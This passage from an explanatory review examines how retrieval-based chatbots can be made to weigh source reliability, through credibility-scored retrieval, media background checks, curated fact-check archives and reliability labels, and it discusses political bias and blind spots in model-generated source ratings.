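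Setting $\alpha$ to 0.4 worked best, which gives credibility slightly more weight than relevance. The system then links the highest-scoring statements into chains, because the test questions require combining several facts. Scoring each statement separately can keep a true statement from an unreliable document, which a score for the whole site would rank low.

The test used 1,000 questions from each of three collections, with Wikipedia documents and one false document per question that a language model had written. In one condition, the researchers supplied the correct scores, 10 for Wikipedia and 1 for the planted document. In the other, a model had to produce the scores. These are the shares of exactly correct answers on one collection, HotPotQA, with Llama 3 8B writing the answers:

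| Method | Correct scores supplied | Scores from a model |
|---|---|---|
| Printing each document's score in the prompt | 48.4% | 38.5% |
| ReliableRAG, giving the model only the chosen statements | 53.4% | 40.3% |
| ReliableRAG, giving the model the documents they came from | 55.1% | 32.3% |

Ordinary retrieval got 49.9% without the false document and 19.3% with it. Credibility scores undid much of this damage, even when a model produced them, but most of the benefit came from having scores at all. When a model supplied the scores, the full system beat the simple method of printing them by less than two points on this collection, though its lead was 4 to 7 points on the other two. The version that did best with correct scores did worst with a model's scores, probably because overrating a single statement brings back the whole false document.

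The best result, 55.1%, is an upper limit because it assumes the system already knows which documents are false. The more realistic figure is 40.3%, though that test was still fairly artificial because the same model, GLM-4-Flash, wrote the false documents and scored their credibility. Stronger models produced better scores. In a simplified version of the system, replacing GLM-4-Flash with a larger 2026 model raised correct answers from 34.4% to 41.3%.

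A more basic problem is that the scoring model judges each statement from what it learned in training. It can reject the claim that Einstein was the first to win the Nobel Prize in Physics, but it has little basis for judging a claim about the death toll at an obscure mill. Hwang and colleagues object to an earlier method for the same reason, since people add retrieval to supply facts the model hasn't learned.

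### Telling the model about its sources

A system can also give the model a description of each source and let the model judge the source itself. *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* (Schlichtkrull, 2024) proposes short summaries of who owns and funds a site, its known biases and the fact-checks it has failed. Media Bias/Fact Check publishes similar reports, but of the 40 sources used in a small test, 11 had no report and another nine had an incomplete one.

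Schlichtkrull therefore had GPT-3.5 write the background checks from Google results for seven standard queries about each site. They were thin. They contained about 26% of the facts in the human-written reports and contradicted about 6%. (The automatic scoring was imperfect, and gave the human reports themselves only 84%.)

He then chose 20 questions about controversial subjects or known misinformation. For each question, he took two pages that disagreed with each other from Google's first page of results. GPT-4 Turbo answered from one page at a time, with and without a background check. Eleven researchers in related fields compared the answers. They preferred the one written with a background check in 165 of 220 comparisons and the one without in 26, and had no preference in 29. On a scale from 1 to 5 for how misleading the answers were, they rated those written with a background check 1.6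 and the others 2.6.

This experiment is especially relevant to faithful repetition, because a background check gives the model a reason to doubt a page even when it has no other page to compare it with. But the judges rated how good the answers seemed, and an answer that discusses who owns its source looks careful even if its conclusion is wrong. The judges preferred answers with background checks even when the page was trustworthy.

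Ge and colleagues tested the same idea against known verdicts, and the gains were much smaller. When the models answered directly, adding source descriptions beside the passages raised the score of Llama 3.1 and Mistral by about 2 to 4 points out of 100. (The paper's text mentions a 10-point gain, but its table of results doesn't show one for a comparable method.) The score is macro F1, which is built from precision $P$, the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right, and recall $R$, the share of true claims to which it answers "yes":

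$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

The researchers calculate this for "yes" and for "no" and average the two. They need such a measure because about 80% of the claims are false, so a model that always answered "no" would be about 80% accurate. Hardly any method in the study was more accurate.

The descriptions helped more at this stage than credibility scores did in the ranking. Ge and colleagues suggest that reducing a description to a single number loses useful detail. Asking the models to write an answer for each passage and then resolve the disagreements, instead of answering directly, lowered Mistral's accuracy by 11 points. The descriptions also make prompts longer, which may cancel some of the benefit. The researchers attribute Qwen-2's weak results to this. Newer models handle long texts better, so the descriptions might help more today.

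### Curated evidence

A developer can let the model search only a collection that somebody has already checked. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) built such a collection from 24,451 PolitiFact articles for *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*. They asked 15 models from 2024 and early 2025 to predict PolitiFact's verdicts on more than 6,000 claims, using its six labels from "True" to "Pants on Fire".

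Without any documents, the models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3 out of 1 on macro F1. When they received the most similar summaries from the collection, their scores rose by 233% on average. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that GPT-4o achieved the best score, 0.90, up from 0.27.

However, each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the summary of the claim being checked was among the top three results 96% of the time, so the model mostly had to recognise the right summary and copy its label. That helps when someone asks about a claim PolitiFact has already checked, but the test gives little evidence of how well a model could use curated evidence to judge a new one. A harder test would remove the matching summary and check whether the model abstains, reasons from related articles or copies the verdict on a similar claim.

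Ordinary web search also helped OpenAI's models more than the paper's description of "moderate gains" suggests. Search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, to roughly 0.77, and adding the curated summaries raised it by another 0.16. Google's Gemini 2.0 models did worse with search than without it and hardly ever cited a page. These models are now old, and DeVerna and colleagues didn't test breaking news.

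Other trusted collections have the same limits. Alber and colleagues screened answers with a medical knowledge graph, but they could check only the claims it covered. A curated collection works best for questions that experts have already answered, so it works less well for data voids, which are by definition subjects experts haven't addressed yet.

### Publishing more fact-checks

If a chatbot repeats a false story because it can't find anything better, publishing a fact-check should help. DeVerna and colleagues provide indirect evidence for this. When GPT-4o searched the web, it linked to PolitiFact's article about the claim in 46% of its answers, so the articles probably account for much of the improvement. But PolitiFact had checked every claim in the study, so there were no unchecked claims for comparison. The study also used PolitiFact's verdicts as the correct answers, so a model that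 copied a PolitiFact mistake would be marked correct.

The results from Full Fact and from Tian and Rizoiu also suggest that corrections can help, though not always.

A fact-checking organisation could measure the effect more directly by collecting 200 new rumours, publishing fact-checks on a random 100 of them first, and asking chatbots about all 200 a few days later. If chatbots repeated 30% of the unchecked rumours and 15% of the checked ones, the difference would be about 2.6 times its standard error, which is large enough to detect. Random choice would rule out improvements to the chatbots as the explanation. Fact-checkers can't cover everything at once, so a delay of a few days would do little harm if the test excluded urgent rumours, such as false medical advice.

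A fact-check also has to be easy for machines to find and interpret, or it can spread the false claim further, as the article about glue on pizza did. Putting the correction in the headline and near every mention of the claim would probably reduce this risk, because a retrieval system may pass only one paragraph to the model.

### Labels for readers

NewsGuard's reliability labels became available in ChatGPT and Gemini in May 2026, but no published study seems to have measured their effect on what readers believe. Two small experiments with similar information had mixed results.

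Schlichtkrull asked his 11 participants to answer questions from two conflicting pages, sometimes with a background check on each page. On a five-point scale, they rated the difficulty of deciding which page to trust at 1.95 with the checks and 2.88 without them. He doesn't report whether they chose the right page more often. In the study by Ge and colleagues, four researchers judged claims with conflicting evidence. Their accuracy was 49% without information about the sources, 50% with expert ratings and descriptions, and 48% with machine-written descriptions added. Each person judged only ten claims, so these results don't rule out a useful effect.

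Labels might help people more than the links do, because readers can see them without clicking. Orange highlighting, which is also visible without a click, lowered trust in Li and Aral's experiment. Many readers could use the help, since the people who annotated pages for Ge and colleagues thought that about 70% of the misleading sources Media Bias/Fact Check had flagged as unreliable were trustworthy.

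A reliability label can also lead people to trust a wrong answer. If a chatbot misreads an article in a good newspaper and shows a high reliability score beside the citation, the reader has more reason to believe the error. Experiments on labels should therefore include false answers that cite reputable sources as well as ones that cite weak sources.

### Who decides what is reliable

All of these remedies depend on a person or a system to judge how reliable sources are. They differ in who or what makes that judgment and in how closely their tests resembled real use.

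| Remedy | Who judges reliability | What the test used |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted ranking (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon) | The designers, by type of source | A small health collection with planted falsehoods |
| RA-RAG (Hwang and colleagues) | The other sources, by agreement | Machine-written documents, and a small check with Google News |
| ReliableRAG (Jiang and colleagues) | A language model | Wikipedia pages and machine-written falsehoods |
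| Background checks (Schlichtkrull) | A language model, from Google results | Real pages for 20 questions |
| Source descriptions and ranking (Ge and colleagues) | Media Bias/Fact Check, with a model filling gaps | Archived web pages |
| Curated evidence (DeVerna and colleagues) | PolitiFact | PolitiFact's archive, with live web search for comparison |

Language models would be the cheapest way to judge sources, because they can rate millions of sites in any language. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2024) asked eight models from OpenAI, Google and Meta to rate the credibility of news outlets. The models' ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.59 with those of human experts and 0.81 with each other. Larger models more often declined to rate an outlet for lack of information, while smaller ones were more likely to make something up.

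Because the models agree with each other so much, they also share many of their errors, and asking several of them doesn't help much. If the rank correlations behave like ordinary ones, the average of all eight models' ratings would correlate with the experts' at only

$$\frac{0.59 \times \sqrt{8}}{\sqrt{1 + 7 \times 0.81}} \approx 0.65.$$

Models do better when they only have to spot the least reliable sites. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), three models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97% of the outlets it considers unreliable. They also correctly classified more than 90% of the outlets at the high and low ends of Media Bias/Fact Check's scale, so they weren't just calling everything unreliable. A model may therefore be good enough to flag notorious sites, but not to judge which of two ordinary newspapers is more reliable.

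#### Political slant

Many critics worry that ratings favour one political side. Yang and Menczer found that every model they tested rated US outlets with a liberal bias. When they told a model to take on a partisan identity, its ratings shifted strongly towards that side. A chatbot that adapts to its user's politics could therefore rely on different sources for different people. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* also found that models rated outlets higher or lower than NewsGuard did, depending on the outlet's political orientation.

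DeVerna and colleagues found a similar tilt in the sources that OpenAI's search models cited. Nearly 99% of the rated sources were "generally credible" by NewsGuard's standard, but they leaned left overall, even with PolitiFact excluded. The researchers note that this could come from the models, the search systems, or a real correlation between accuracy and political leaning. Their measure of leaning is also indirect, because it is based on whether Democrats or Republicans shared a site on Twitter, which describes the site's audience rather than its articles.

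Neither study can settle whether the ratings are unfair. Comparing models with human experts shows where they differ, but the experts could be biased too. A better test would be to check a random sample of factual claims from left- and right-leaning outlets with the same rating and compare how often each side makes errors. If the right-leaning outlets made fewer errors, the ratings would be too harsh on them.

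#### Small and foreign outlets

Raters have rarely assessed small, new or non-English outlets. The weighted ranking formula gives an unknown source a value of 0.35, which is lower than the value it gives a user post, so a careful local newspaper that nobody has rated would rank below an equally relevant anonymous comment. That newspaper may be the only good source on a local subject.

Trusting every unknown site by default would be risky too, since the *Kalamazoo Beacon* and the copies of Russell & Bromley's shop were also new sites. Automatic background checks might help, but they missed most of the facts in human-written reports, and Ge and colleagues found no clear advantage in adding machine-written descriptions for unrated sites. A chatbot can cross-check claims from a site that has no reputation, but only if other sources cover the same subject. When an unrated site is the only source,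 it may be best for the chatbot to give the information, name the site and say that it couldn't confirm the claim elsewhere.

#### Official sources that are wrong

A system that favors institutional sources will repeat their mistakes and, in the case of some governments, their lies. With the weights above, an erroneous government page with a similarity of 0.60 scores 0.54, so it would rank ahead of a newspaper's correction with a similarity of 0.70, which scores 0.53. State media make this worse because they could count as a government source or as established news.

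Cross-checking could expose an unreliable official source if enough other sources contradict it. But newspapers often repeat official statements, and a method that counts agreeing sources would treat those reports as confirmation. Hwang and colleagues also warn that a reliable source can suddenly become unreliable, for example if someone hacks its account, so a designer has to keep updating the reliability estimates.

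Schlichtkrull accepts that no method can establish trust from nothing. A background check draws on other websites, which would need checking too, so it can only help people who already trust some sources. He therefore wants systems to show what is known about a source's owners, funding and record instead of issuing a verdict, and he advises against using his data for automated content moderation. Such descriptions also allow finer judgments than a score. For example, a reader who knows that a mining ministry runs a website can doubt its account of a mine collapse but still believe the opening hours it lists for the ministry's museum.
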